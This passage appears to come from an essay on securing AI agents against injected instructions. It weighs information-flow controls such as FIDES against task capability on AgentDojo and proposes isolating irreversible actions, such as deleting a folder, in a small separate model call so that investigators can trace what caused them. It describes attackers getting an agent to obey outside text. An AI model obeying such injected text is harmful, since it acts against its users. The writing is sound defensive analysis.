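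The objection is that people often want an agent because it can decide what to do from what it reads. About 43% of AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks required this. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, but an attacker also wants the agent to obey outside text. FIDES blocked most of these tasks on purpose.

Longer tasks probably mix more information from earlier steps. When an agent looks for a fault in a large program, it may choose its 150th action because of an error message from step 10, a failed repair at step 60 and a test result at step 149. An agent that couldn't combine these would be worse at its job. These dependencies are real, so even a perfect tracing tool would keep them and produce a large trace. Sightline's finding that most inputs to a model call affect the output also suggests that such dependencies are real.

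I find the case for traceability more convincing than the case against it for routine office work, but less convincing for open-ended research and programming. AgentDojo's tasks are much shorter than 200 steps, so its results are weak evidence of how much a long-running agent would lose if it had to keep its inputs separate.

A developer may be able to combine two designs in one run. The agent could mix its inputs freely while it explores, but use a small separate context for any action that is hard to undo. Before deleting a folder, for example, it could make a new model call that receives only the user's request, a list of the folder's contents and the agent's reason for deleting it. An investigator would then have three texts to test instead of 399, and could try every combination of them in eight runs. The agent's reason might still depend on anything in the longer context, so the full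 trace has to be available, but the investigator would need to open it only if the reason turned out to have caused the action.
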